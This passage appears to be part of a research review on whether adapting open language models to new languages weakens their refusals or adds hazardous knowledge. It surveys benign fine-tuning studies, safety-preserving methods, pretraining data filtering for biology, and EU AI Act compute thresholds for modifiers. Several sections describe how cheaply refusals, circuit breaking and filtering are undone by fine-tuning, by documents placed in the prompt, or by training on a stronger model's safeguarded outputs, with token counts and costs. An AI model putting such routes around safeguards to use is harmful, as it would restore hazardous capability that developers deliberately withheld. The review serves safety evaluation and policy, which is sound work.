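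## Experiments on whether language training weakens refusals

Developers have published little about the hazardous knowledge of the models that small teams adapt, but several research groups have measured how further training affects refusals. The weakening of refusals first appeared in English. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports that Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B complied with more harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data for mathematics, sentiment classification or code. The paper treats this weakening as a form of catastrophic forgetting.

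### A thousand harmless examples in nine languages

Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, tested whether the same thing happens in other languages. They used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to write 1,000 requests and answers in English, and checked by hand that none touched on safety. They then used Gemini to translate the set into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog, so every model learned from roughly the same content.

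The team fine-tuned two sizes each of Llama 3.2, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, ranging from 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters. All six models already followed instructions and refused some harmful requests. The team used LoRA, which saves compute by training a small number of extra weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. In the main experiment, they trained each model on the data once and repeated every run three times.

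They then gave the models SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 harmful requests on 44 topics, in English and in the language of training. Native speakers corrected the translated requests. A translation model turned the answers into English, and a grading model judged whether each complied.

The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that the smallest model in each family complied with, before and after training.

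| Model | Training language | English test | Test in the training language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | English | 30.2 → 65.5 | – |
| Gemma 3 1B | Portuguese | 30.2 → 72.0 | 17.7 → 60.3 |
| Gemma 3 1B | Hindi | 30.2 → 76.8 | 16.6 → 42.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | English | 34.5 → 38.4 | – |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Portuguese | 34.5 → 49.5 | 13.2 → 25.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Hindi | 34.5 → 50.5 | 23.0 → 13.7 |
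| Qwen3 0.6B | English | 83.2 → 69.8 | – |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Portuguese | 83.2 → 72.5 | 65.7 → 43.0 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | Hindi | 83.2 → 36.5 | 42.3 → 4.8 |

Gemma 3 1B changed the most. Its compliance in English was highest after training on Hindi, and its compliance in the training language was highest after training on Portuguese. Irish was the only training language that did not sharply raise the model's compliance, possibly because the Irish data was poor. Reviewers judged 17% of the sampled Irish translations inaccurate, compared with at most 2% for any other language.

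After training, Qwen3 0.6B complied with fewer harmful requests, but it also answered fewer harmless ones. This suggests that the training damaged the model and probably didn't make it safer. When the team trained models for five passes over the data, compliance with harmful requests often fell to zero, apparently because of similar damage.

The 3- and 4-billion-parameter models generally changed less, but one of them had the largest relative rise in compliance. After training in Portuguese, Gemma 3 4B complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. Its compliance in English barely changed after training in English.

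The size of these effects depends on the training recipe as well as the language. With a gentler setting, Portuguese training raised Gemma 3 1B's compliance in English from 30.2% to 36.8%, compared with 72.0% in the main experiment. The training also used only a thousand examples, far less than the 35.7 billion tokens used for the Estonian model, and most language projects adapt larger models. Hawkins and colleagues ran a smaller check on Llama 3.1 8B, whose compliance in English also rose, though more after English training than after Hindi. Their results are good evidence that harmless training in a new language can weaken refusals, but they can't be used to predict how much a particular project will weaken them.

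### Why the training language and the test language both matter

Training Gemma 3 4B in languages other than English generally made it comply less in English, while its compliance in the training language rose sharply. An adapter who ran only the usual English test would have wrongly concluded that the model had become safer. By contrast, every training language raised Llama 3.2 3B's compliance in English, but only about half raised its compliance in the training language itself.

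The training language affects how the weights change. Hawkins and colleagues measured how far training shifted each model's internal separation of harmful requests from harmless ones. In five of the six models, English training caused the largest shift, yet it often changed compliance least. Training in other languages often caused smaller shifts but larger changes in behaviour, with models refusing more or complying more depending on the model family. This is a correlation across a few training languages, so it hints at the cause of the behaviour changes but does not establish it.

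Before training, Gemma 3 1B complied with 30.2% of harmful requests in English but only 17.7% in Portuguese. It may have refused more readily in Portuguese, or it may have been worse at understanding the requests and writing useful answers. In the second case, some of the rise in compliance after training came from better Portuguese rather than weaker refusals.

Better Portuguese can't explain why the model complied with more harmful requests in English, though, because it was already proficient in English. Its compliance with harmless requests also hardly changed. Refusals therefore did weaken in this model, and the English column of the table is the clearest evidence.

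### When a confused answer counts as safe

*Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* tested how Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, responded to harmful requests that mixed English with Hindi or Romanian, before any fine-tuning. Volunteers ran the study with support from Cohere Labs, the research arm of the Canadian AI company Cohere. The model refused only 66% of the requests. In about 30% of cases it was confused: it replied in the wrong language, translated the request instead of answering it, or wrote something incoherent. A test that only sorts answers into harmful and not harmful would have counted these confused replies as safe and rated the model 96% safe.

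Language adaptation is meant to clear up this kind of confusion. Suppose a model refuses 66 of 100 harmful requests, gives confused answers to 30 and complies with 4. Training in the language then removes the confusion, turning half of the 30 confused answers into refusals and half into harmful answers. The model now refuses 81 requests and complies with 19, so its safety score on the two-way test drops from 96 to 81 even though it refuses more often. The added risk is real, since users get 19 harmful answers instead of 4, but it comes from the model's improved ability in the language. More refusal training in that language would be the obvious remedy, but trying to preserve the model's earlier refusals would not help much.

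Studies differ in how they score incoherent answers. The grading instructions in *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) count incoherent or nonsensical answers as safe. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation* (2026) counts invalid answers as failures, and reports that harmful requests in Swahili still succeeded 63.81% of the time against Qwen3 8B after safety training. Most of those successful attacks produced invalid answers. Because the same incoherent answer would make a model look safer in one study and more dangerous in the other, anyone adapting a model should count refusals, harmful answers and incoherent answers separately.

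### Three attempts to keep the original model's behaviour

Most language adaptation uses far more text than the Hawkins experiment did, and much of that text is raw, with no requests or answers. Three methods are meant to stop this training from erasing what the developer taught the model.

**Source-Shielded Updates** protects a model's existing abilities by freezing some of its weights before training it on a new language. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Target Language Adaptation of LLMs via Source-Shielded Updates* (2025), Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues used 500 examples from the original instruction data to find the weights that matter most to those abilities. They froze these weights, about half of the total, and trained the rest on the new language. They tested the method on OLMo 2, an open model with published training data, using 200 million tokens each of Nepali, Kyrgyz,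 Amharic, Hausa and Igbo.

For comparison, they also trained the model the ordinary way, letting every weight change. The table gives average English scores in percent for the 7-billion-parameter version.

| English test | Original | Ordinary full training | Source-Shielded Updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 85.1 | 79.7 | 85.0 |
| Following instructions | 67.5 | 45.6 | 66.9 |
| Mathematics | 79.6 | 60.8 | 75.2 |
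| Academic knowledge (MMLU) | 61.8 | 58.0 | 60.6 |
| Writing code | 44.5 | about 22 | about 40 |

Ordinary training lowered the 13-billion-parameter model's safety score from 82.1 to 73.7, while shielded training lowered it only to 80.5. Shielding did little harm to performance in the new languages, where the shielded 7B model scored higher than the ordinarily trained one on every test. The team measured safety only in English, which is the main gap because a model can keep its English refusals and still answer harmful requests in Igbo.

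**ElChat** repairs a chat model after language training. In *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues, 2024), the same group trained chat versions of Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B on raw text in seven Asian and African languages. They then blended each trained model with the original chat model and restored the original weights for the special tokens that mark conversation turns. These repairs added 13 to 14 points on an English instruction-following test, but the models still scored below the originals. Llama also lost 7 points on MMLU and 12 on a set of hard reasoning problems.

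ElChat improved on the original models in all three of its safety tests, which the team ran in the new languages. These tests measure whether a model avoids common falsehoods and prefers harmless sentences to hateful ones, so they give no direct evidence about whether it refuses to help with a weapon.

In **DIPLomA**, Sarasua, Corral and Saralegi (2025) added the developer's chat training after the language training. They adapted the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 8B to Basque with a corpus of 531 million words plus some English, then added the full difference in weights between Meta's Instruct and pretrained versions. The Estonian team used the same arithmetic but added only half of the difference.

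Sarasua and colleagues tested refusals with 100 harmful requests. The scores below are the percentages of answers judged safe. People judged the Basque answers, and GPT-4o judged the English ones.

| Model | Safe in Basque | Safe in English |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 7 | 94 |
| Instruct version fine-tuned on Basque and English requests and answers | 23 | 90 |
| Basque-adapted pretrained version, fine-tuned on the same data | 5 | 15 |
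| DIPLomA | 55 | 94 |

DIPLomA kept the English score and greatly improved the Basque one. It did the same in Welsh, where the score rose from 21 to 86, and in Swahili (26 to 79), although for these languages the team relied on machine translation and GPT-4o's judgment. When the team left out the English text and adapted the model on Basque alone, the English score was only 72, though the Basque score was somewhat higher.

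The 15 in the third row is the largest loss of English safety in any of these adaptation experiments, and forgetting probably explains little of it. That model started from a pretrained version with no refusal training, and the instruction data evidently didn't supply enough. *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) also found low safety in Basque when its model started from a pretrained version, while starting from an Instruct version preserved much of that version's safety. The choice of starting version and instruction data may therefore affect refusals more than the raw text does.

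DIPLomA's results are encouraging for the Estonian model, but they don't establish how much Meta's chat training restored. Sarasua and colleagues tried adding smaller fractions of the difference, but compared them on instruction following and language quality, not safety.

Some published derivatives are also about as safe as their base models, or safer. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (2025) found that SEA-LION models, which adapt Gemma and Llama to Southeast Asian languages, gave safe answers more often than their bases in scenarios drawn from local culture. *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* reports that Wolof versions of Qwen3 with 4 to 14 billion parameters mostly kept their safety scores, while the 0.6-billion-parameter version got worse at several skills.

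### Teaching refusals in the new language

Before anyone adapted it, Meta's Instruct model gave safe answers 94% of the time in English but only 7% in Basque. Some of the other Basque answers may have been too garbled to judge, but the model clearly had few Basque refusals for language training to weaken. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern in 12 European languages. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct gave harmful answers to 0.6% of their harmful requests in English, 33.7% in Slovenian and 34.6% in Latvian. The 70-billion-parameter version had much lower rates, at 7.4% in Slovenian and 5.6% in Latvian.

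The obvious response is to train the model to refuse in the languages it will be used in. Krasnodębska and colleagues wrote harmful requests, paired each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and used them to train non-refusing versions of Llama to prefer the refusal. They used about 2,900 examples per language, far fewer than a team adapting a model typically collects for instruction tuning.

For the 70B model, training on examples in all 12 languages worked much better than training on English examples alone. In the six languages with less training data available, the rate of harmful answers averaged 0.8% after multilingual training and 9.1% after English-only training. The 8B results are less clear. In the same six languages, English-only training left fewer harmful answers than multilingual training (3.3% compared with 6.0%), but the model then often replied in a different language from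 the user's. The team concludes that English-only training isn't enough, which the 70B results support better than the 8B results do.

This result is relevant to the Estonian model because it shows that refusals can carry over from English at 8 billion parameters. But the 12 languages did not include Estonian, and the Estonian team's preference data was about helpfulness rather than refusals.

Refusal training typically lowered scores on a multilingual version of MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by less than one percentage point. However, the 8B model's answers became less fluent and less correct, mainly in the languages with less training data.

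### Does a derivative keep the knowledge and lose the refusals?

The experiments support only part of the idea that language training removes a model's refusals and leaves its knowledge intact. If both were true, every derivative would be close to the helpful-only variants that OpenAI and Thinking Machines tested.

Ordinary full training on a new language lowered OLMo 2 7B's safety and MMLU scores by about 6% each. In the 13B model, safety fell by 10% and MMLU by about 3%. The models' ability to apply knowledge fell much more. The 7B model's instruction-following score dropped by a third and its coding score by half. Averaged over the English tests, full training cut performance by 20.3% in the 7B model and 22.3% in the 13B model.

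A model in that state would be less useful to an attacker than its base, even if it refused less. This offers limited reassurance, because the model retained most of its academic knowledge, and developers who adapt models usually make them usable again afterwards, as the Estonian team did.

General ability is a poor guide to refusals. Hawkins and colleagues tested their models on a shortened version of MMLU and found no consistent relationship between scores and compliance with harmful requests. Gemma 3 1B tended to comply with more harmful requests as its score improved, while Llama 3.2 1B complied with more as its score fell. Developers who adapt a model can't infer from stable benchmark scores that its refusals are stable too.

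None of these experiments measured hazardous knowledge, and an MMLU average can hide a gain in a single subject. No published study appears to have measured both refusals and hazardous knowledge in the same language-adapted model. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run, since Yamaguchi and colleagues have released their adapted OLMo models and anyone can download the WMDP questions. If a base model's developer has already tested a helpful-only variant, measuring hazardous knowledge would be more useful than measuring refusals, because the developer's test already allows for lost refusals.

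## Experiments on whether new training data adds hazardous knowledge

Removing a model's refusals can reveal only what it already knows, so experiments on refusals can't show whether the text used to adapt it might teach it something dangerous. The best evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers kept hazardous biology out of a model's original training data, then measured how much of the missing knowledge later training added. Their results are the early support for Thinking Machines' idea that much dangerous biological knowledge comes from particular documents.

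### Filtering biology out of pretraining

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The data was mostly English web pages, with extra scientific and instructional text in the last 50 billion tokens. The main models differed only in which text the team had removed, so any difference in their scores should come from those removals.

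The filter began with a list of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model had extracted from papers on risky biology. About 8% of the web pages contained at least two of these terms. The strong version of the filter discarded every such document. The weak version did the same with the web pages, but in the final 50 billion tokens it used a small classifier to check the flagged documents and kept about half of them. Even the team's most compute-intensive filtering setup added less than 1% to the computing needed for training.

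To measure the effect, the team used the biology questions from WMDP, the multiple-choice exam that Meta also gave to Muse Glimmer. The questions cover knowledge that is related to biological weapons but not itself dangerous. For nearly a third of them, three other models all picked the right answer when shown only the answer choices. The team therefore also scored the tested models without those questions, and in a format where the model never sees the choices side by side. The table gives scores in percent, and random guessing would score about 25.

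| Test | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All WMDP biology questions | 52.8 | 39.9 | 41.2 |
| Without the guessable questions | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| Without seeing the choices together | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| General academic exam (MMLU) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |

The filtered models scored at about chance on tests that didn't allow comparison of the answer choices. Filtering removed little or no general knowledge. But all of these models were weak. Training stopped once the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP, whereas Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scores 72.4% on the same questions.

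### What 305 million tokens of papers put back

The team then imitated an attacker by fine-tuning the models on 24,453 papers about risky biology. This collection included papers that WMDP's questions were based on, so the models trained on source material for the test. They went through the collection twice, for a total of 305 million tokens over 10,000 training steps.

*Deep Ignorance*, by O'Brien and colleagues, reports that the filtered models resisted "up to" 305 million tokens of training, which is where the experiment stopped. EleutherAI, the nonprofit lab behind the models, explains in a blog post about the study that it counted a model as resistant if it still scored below the unfiltered one afterwards. Every model's score rose, and the filtered models finished noticeably behind. The 305 million tokens of very well-chosen text therefore restored part of the missing knowledge, and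 it is unclear how much text would restore all of it.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the computing for one run of such an attack costs about $50. It also says 305 million tokens are enough to recover the lost performance, a stronger claim than EleutherAI makes. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be harder to obtain, since the WMDP datasets and exam cost more than $200,000 to make. That obstacle matters less for a national language project, whose main job is collecting billions of words, although it isn't looking for papers like these.

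In a second run, which resembles language adaptation more closely, the team fine-tuned the filtered models on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and their scores on hazardous biology didn't improve. For comparison, the team had also treated the unfiltered model with circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's processing of harmful topics. Training on WikiText quickly undid that protection. General text can therefore revive knowledge that a developer has only suppressed, but there is no sign that it supplies knowledge the model never had. WikiText is in English. The result would probably be the same in another language, but this is untested.

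Filtering failed when the team put the information in the prompt. They wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. The filtered models scored near chance without the relevant abstract, but almost as well as the unfiltered model with it. Circuit breaking prevented this until the team also fine-tuned the models, and no defence withstood both attacks together. The team points out that someone with a search tool good enough to find such papers could also read them without a model's help. Still, someone who connects a derivative to a library of documents can, without any training, give it access to knowledge the base model lacks, so a test of that derivative should include the library.

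### Later experiments reversed filtering with far less data

Follow-up work in 2026 found filtering much easier to undo, though on different material and with different measures.

| | *Deep Ignorance* | Glarou and Jaggi | Maiwald and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 6.9 billion parameters | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Removed from pretraining | Text on risky biology | Medical text | Viral proteins |
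| Added back | 305 million tokens of selected papers | 0.1 million tokens of biomedical papers | Proteins from the removed virus families |
| Measure of recovery | Exam questions | Predicting biomedical text | Predicting protein sequences and effects of mutations |
| Result | Partial recovery | Full recovery | Almost full recovery, for $47 to $79 |

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous subjects. They removed the most medical fifth of the training text, then measured how much biomedical text a model needed before it could predict such text as well as a model trained on the unfiltered text. Their largest model needed about 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of 16 papers from the *Deep Ignorance* collection. They also tested a defence that periodically trains the model to be worse at medical text during pretraining. This raised the requirement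 to 2.1 million tokens, still far less than a language project's corpus.

Better next-word prediction does not establish that 16 papers can restore a model's medical knowledge, because prediction depends partly on vocabulary and style, which a model can pick up quickly. *MedLLM* (2026) trained a very small model, with 0.1 billion parameters, on 1.26 billion tokens of medical text. The model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts text) fell by about half, but its average exam score only went from 29.9% to 30.0%. A larger model would probably have retained more facts, but the result shows why anyone adapting a model should measure its knowledge with questions.

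The models that Maiwald and colleagues tested work with protein sequences, not ordinary language, so their costs don't carry over to an Estonian or Thai chatbot. The study does show that training on new data can cheaply undo a developer's filtering when that data closely matches what the developer removed. The *Deep Ignorance* result with Wikipedia articles is the opposite extreme, and language corpora lie between the two, probably much nearer to Wikipedia.

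### How much relevant text could a language corpus contain?

Suppose an adapter's corpus has 100 billion tokens, and 0.3% of it is the kind of text that the base model's developer removed. That is 300 million tokens, about as many as the filtered models were trained on in the attack. The attack used every paper twice, so 0.15% of the corpus would supply as much distinct text.

Most language projects are smaller. If 0.3% of the tokens were relevant, the Estonian model's 8.6 billion tokens of Estonian would contain 26 million relevant tokens, and ThaiLLM's 64 billion tokens of Thai would contain 192 million. That share is plausible under a loose definition of relevant text. The *Deep Ignorance* filter flagged 0.94% of the web pages on a less strict setting than the one used in the main experiments.

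But 300 million tokens of loosely related text would almost certainly teach a model much less than the papers did. Experts had selected those papers for their subject, and some were the sources of the exam questions. The medical text in a national corpus is more likely to cover symptoms, treatments and hospital services, and the chemistry to come from school lessons and product information. A model could train on much of this text without encountering the specific findings that the exam tests.

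If the flagged 0.94% of pages in *Deep Ignorance* were of average length, the unfiltered model's first 500 billion training tokens included about 4.7 billion from those pages. The model still scored only 43% on the questions that were hard to guess. Another 300 million tokens of similar quality would increase the amount of flagged text by about 6%, which is unlikely to change the score much.

Dilution may also reduce the effect. The attack trained the models only on risky biology, whereas the hypothetical corpus has more than 300 other tokens for every relevant one. The experiment didn't test a comparable mixture, so how much dilution matters is unknown.

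These reasons for calm depend on what the corpus contains, and a collection of university theses or research reports could be much more dangerous than its size suggests. Adapters can screen a corpus with the filtering code that O'Brien and colleagues have released, which takes little compute compared with training on it. However, the code's term list is in English, so it would miss much of an Estonian corpus until someone translated it and tested the result. Even with a good translation, unwanted passages often sit inside otherwise harmless documents, as *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes. An adapter who filters whole documents therefore has to throw away useful text or let some of those passages through.

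### Bases that are safe because they lack knowledge

The data used to adapt a model can make the most difference when the base model is safe because it lacks hazardous knowledge. A helpful-only test will correctly show that such a model has little of this knowledge, but that result is no longer reliable once someone trains the model on the kind of text its developer removed.

For the coverage test, a developer who relies on filtering should therefore put some of the removed material back before measuring M, as O'Brien and colleagues did but OpenAI didn't for gpt-oss. The developer should also publish how much it added, so that an adapter could compare that amount with an estimate of the relevant text in its own corpus.

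Most of the popular bases probably already have hazardous knowledge, at least as measured by WMDP. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports biology scores of 78.1% to 86.4% for four open models. One of them, gpt-oss-120b, scored 86.3% even though OpenAI had filtered its pretraining data to remove hazardous biology. Either the filter left most of this knowledge in place, or it targeted more dangerous material than WMDP covers.

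A high WMDP score is mildly reassuring about adaptation, because adaptation can add little of the tested knowledge if the base model already has most of it, but it isn't reassuring about the base model. A high score also makes WMDP poor at detecting change, because a model that starts at 86% has little room to improve. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) describes 122 questions withheld as too sensitive to publish. The two models tested scored about the same on these as on the public questions, which supports using the public questions as a proxy for the sensitive ones. But both models are old, and anyone adapting a strong base model in 2026 would need harder questions to detect a gain.

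If developers filter more thoroughly in future, their models will be safer to publish, and adapters' choice of text will matter more.

### Training on security, medicine and chemistry

Some developers use continued pretraining to add specialist knowledge, and their results show how much it can add when the text is concentrated on one subject. Foundation-Sec-8B started from Llama 3.1 8B, like the Estonian model, and continued pretraining on about 5.1 billion tokens of cybersecurity text. According to *Cybersecurity AI (CAI) Dataset* (2026), it matches the much larger Llama 3.1 70B on security tasks. The Estonian team used more than 5.1 billion tokens of Estonian text, so a language project would train on enough text to add a lot of technical knowledge if that text were mostly technical.

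Other studies have found similar gains. In *MiST*, Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (2026) rewrote a small collection of expert-approved security documents as explanations, questions and conversations, then trained two Qwen3 models on them. Average accuracy on security benchmarks rose by 13.1 percentage points for the 8-billion-parameter model and 8.6 points for the 32-billion-parameter model. *Primus* (2025) reports a higher combined score on seven security benchmarks after continued pretraining of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

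These benchmarks mostly measure knowledge that attackers and defenders share, such as how to classify a software weakness or recognise a known attack technique, and don't test whether a model can break into a network. Security knowledge and hacking ability may not rise together, since OpenAI deliberately trained gpt-oss to hack and it barely improved. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (2025) uses tests of factual understanding because its main aim is to assess what pretrained models know. Such tests are a sensible way to check whether training worked, but they don't measure the trained model's hazardous capability.

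Medical training has had less consistent effects, even on medical tasks. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (2025) found that it generally improved performance on these tasks, including exams in college biology and genetics. But *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a medical version of Llama 3.1 8B understood medical jargon less well than its general counterpart. In *Evaluation of Clinical Trials Reporting Quality using Large Language Models* (2025), three biomedical models did worse than their general counterparts at judging reports of clinical trials. None of these three studies tested for gains in knowledge about weapons, but a large accidental gain seems unlikely if training on medical papers doesn't reliably make a model better at medicine. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026)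 examined the safety of medical derivatives, but it tested their behaviour and not their hazardous knowledge.

The only direct evidence that training on harmless data can raise a hazardous capability comes from chemistry. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned open models on harmless chemistry answers from a stronger model and tested them on eight tasks related to chemical weapons. Llama 3.3 70B closed 39% of its gap with the stronger model, and Llama 3.1 8B closed 25%. They started with versions without refusals, so the gains did not come only from greater willingness to answer. An AI model scored the answers, and in a check on 120 pairs it agreed with human experts about which answer was better 88% of the time.

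In the same study, training on about 14 million tokens of ordinary chemistry textbooks produced small gains at best and sometimes made the models worse. Answers on less closely related subjects also helped less. For most adapters, the raw text may therefore be less of a concern than the instruction data, which they often get from stronger models. The Estonian team, for example, used answers from Gemma 3 27B. A general mixture of such answers probably adds little hazardous knowledge, but an adapter who generates thousands of detailed answers on technical chemistry should test the resulting model.

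None of this work on specialist training concerns a language-adapted model. Developers who adapt a model to a new language could run WMDP before and after training, but small changes in score would be hard to interpret. O'Brien and colleagues found that training on exam-style questions, with risky biology filtered out, raised WMDP scores by about 2 points in both filtered and unfiltered models. Training on deliberately false biology documents often raised the filtered models' scores too, perhaps by helping them exploit patterns in the exam. In their comparison of published models, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 3 4B scores 2.8 points above the pretrained one, while the instruction-tuned version of OLMo 2 7B scores 0.9 points below its pretrained version. A rise of 2 or 3 points is therefore weak evidence of new knowledge, though a rise of 10 would need an explanation.

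### Hazardous capability in the new language

Language adaptation may let a model use its existing knowledge in a language where it previously could not, even if it learns no new facts. No published study appears to report a model's hazardous capability in a language before and after adaptation to it. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* (2026) notes that safety research concentrates on English. The multilingual safety tests it describes measure harmful responses and jailbreaks, so their results depend on whether a model refuses as well as on what it knows.

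Research on ordinary facts gives some idea of what to expect. *Crosslingual Capabilities and Knowledge Barriers in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) found that models that translate well can still fail to use knowledge they learned in one language when working in another. According to *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025), the gap between English and most other languages remains throughout pretraining.

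Language adaptation narrows this gap a little. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) continued a model's pretraining on Persian text, after removing the people and things it would be asked about. Apart from lucky guesses, any correct answers in Persian therefore had to come from what the model had learned in English. The model's transfer score was 39.9%, which the researchers take to mean that some of its English knowledge was accessible in Persian but most was not. If hazardous facts behave the same way, adaptation would make only some of them available to Persian speakers.

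The Estonian model's scores on ordinary multiple-choice questions rose sharply in Estonian during continued pretraining but fell slightly in English, so an English-only test would miss the gain.

It could also miss new knowledge. If the barrier between languages works in both directions, a model might learn something from an Estonian research report and recall it only in Estonian. English speakers might still be able to get at it. *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge* (2026) found that working through other languages can, without further training, bring out facts that a model fails to recall when asked directly. For the coverage test, an adapter should therefore use the derivative's highest score across the languages it handles well.

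A score in the new language is harder to interpret, because it also rises when the model understands the questions better. Asking ordinary biology questions in the same language would help to separate better comprehension from added hazardous knowledge. The figures below are invented percentage scores on a four-choice exam.

| Invented test | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology in English | 70 | 69 |
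| Hazardous biology in Estonian | 40 | 62 |
| Ordinary biology in Estonian | 45 | 66 |

The 22-point rise in the model's score on hazardous biology questions is real for an Estonian speaker, but its score on ordinary biology questions rose by 21 points, so better Estonian explains nearly all of the rise. Had the ordinary biology score risen by only 5 points, whoever adapted the model would have good reason to search the training corpus for the source of the rest. The comparison depends on good translations of both sets of questions. An Estonian-speaking biologist would need to check them, because a mistranslated technical term can make a question unanswerable.

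## When the law treats an adapter as the maker of a new model

An adapter who tests for hazardous knowledge before and after language training almost always does so voluntarily. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places most duties for a general-purpose AI model on its provider, the organisation that develops the model and puts it on the EU market under its own name, such as Meta for Llama 3.1. Under the Act's preamble, a modified model can count as a new one, but no article specifies when the person who modified it becomes its provider.

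The European Commission, which enforces these rules, addressed this question in its July 2025 *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines use the term "downstream modifier" for an organisation that modifies someone else's model, including anyone who adapts an open model to a new language.

### A third of the original training compute

Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale harm that the most advanced models could cause, for example by helping people carry out biological or cyber attacks. Because significant changes are hard to measure, the Commission's indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third as much training compute as the original model.

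Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. For ordinary language models that use all their parameters on every token, the Commission suggests an approximation:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The table applies it to Llama 3.1 8B.

| Training | Tokens | FLOP | Share of original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's original training | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 100% |
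| A 100-billion-token adaptation | 100 billion | 4.8 × 10^21 | 0.7% |
| An adaptation that reaches the one-third bar | 5 trillion | 2.4 × 10^23 | 33% |

The Estonian team, at about 0.3%, was far below the threshold. Five trillion tokens is roughly 580 times the Estonian text in its main training mixture, so a project for a small language could reach that total only by adding huge amounts of other text. At the Estonian team's pace, training on that many tokens would take about 1.5 million GPU-hours and cost around $4.5 million at $3 per GPU-hour.

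If an adapter trains all of the model's parameters, the number of parameters appears in both estimates and cancels out:

(6 × P × adaptation tokens) ÷ (6 × P × original tokens) = adaptation tokens ÷ original tokens

The rule then depends only on how much text the adapter used compared with how much the base model's developer used. The Commission chose a relative threshold partly because a fixed one would have been stricter for people who modify large models, since training a large model on a given amount of text takes more compute than training a small one.

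But the same adaptation can therefore count differently depending on the base model. The Commission's annex includes a model trained on 3.3 trillion tokens and another trained on 36 trillion. Training on two trillion tokens of new text would make an adapter the provider in the first case, where the threshold is 1.1 trillion, but not in the second, where it is 12 trillion, even though the text could teach both models the same hazardous facts.

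Training only some of the weights raises the token limit further. LoRA, the method Hawkins and colleagues used, takes roughly a third less compute per token because the original weights stay fixed. An adapter using it on Llama 3.1 8B could train on about 7.5 trillion tokens before reaching the compute threshold.

The rule is harder to apply to merging. When the Estonian team added half of Meta's chat vector to its prototype, the addition itself took almost no compute. The guidelines include a method for counting merged weights toward a model's total training compute, but not toward the size of a modification. The community group that combined Rakuten's changes with DeepSeek-R1 could therefore have made a very different model while using almost no training compute of its own.

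### When the adapter can't work out the base's compute

Some developers don't disclose how much text they trained on. If an adapter can't be expected to know the original compute and can't estimate it, the Commission replaces the relative threshold with a fixed one. That threshold depends on whether the base model counts as a systemic-risk model, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.

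| Base model | Fixed bar for the modification | Tokens to reach it with 8 billion parameters | Tokens to reach it with 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP | 690 billion | 79 billion |
| Systemic risk | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP | 69 trillion | 7.9 trillion |

For ordinary models, the fixed bar can be much lower than the relative one. The Estonian groups' later model, built by training Llama 3.1 70B on about 60 billion more tokens, took roughly 2.5 × 10^22 FLOP. That is 0.4% of Meta's original compute, so the groups are far from becoming providers under the relative rule. If Meta had kept its token count secret and the groups had been unable to estimate it, the fixed bar would have applied, and they would have been three-quarters of the way to it.

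An adapter therefore has a legal reason to choose a base whose developer documents its training. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. But secrecy about token counts doesn't make a model more dangerous to adapt, and the large gap between the two thresholds suggests that neither tracks risk closely.

### Large changes below the bar

In experiments on lost refusals and hazardous knowledge, far less training than the rule requires had substantial effects. This table compares two of these experiments with the Estonian adaptation.

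| Further training | Tokens as a share of the base's | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Estonian text, mathematics, code and general text added to Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3% | Much better Estonian |
| Cybersecurity text added to Llama 3.1 8B (Foundation-Sec-8B) | 0.03% | Matched Llama 3.1 70B on security tasks |
| Papers on risky biology added to a filtered model (O'Brien and colleagues) | 0.06% | Recovered part of the missing hazardous knowledge |

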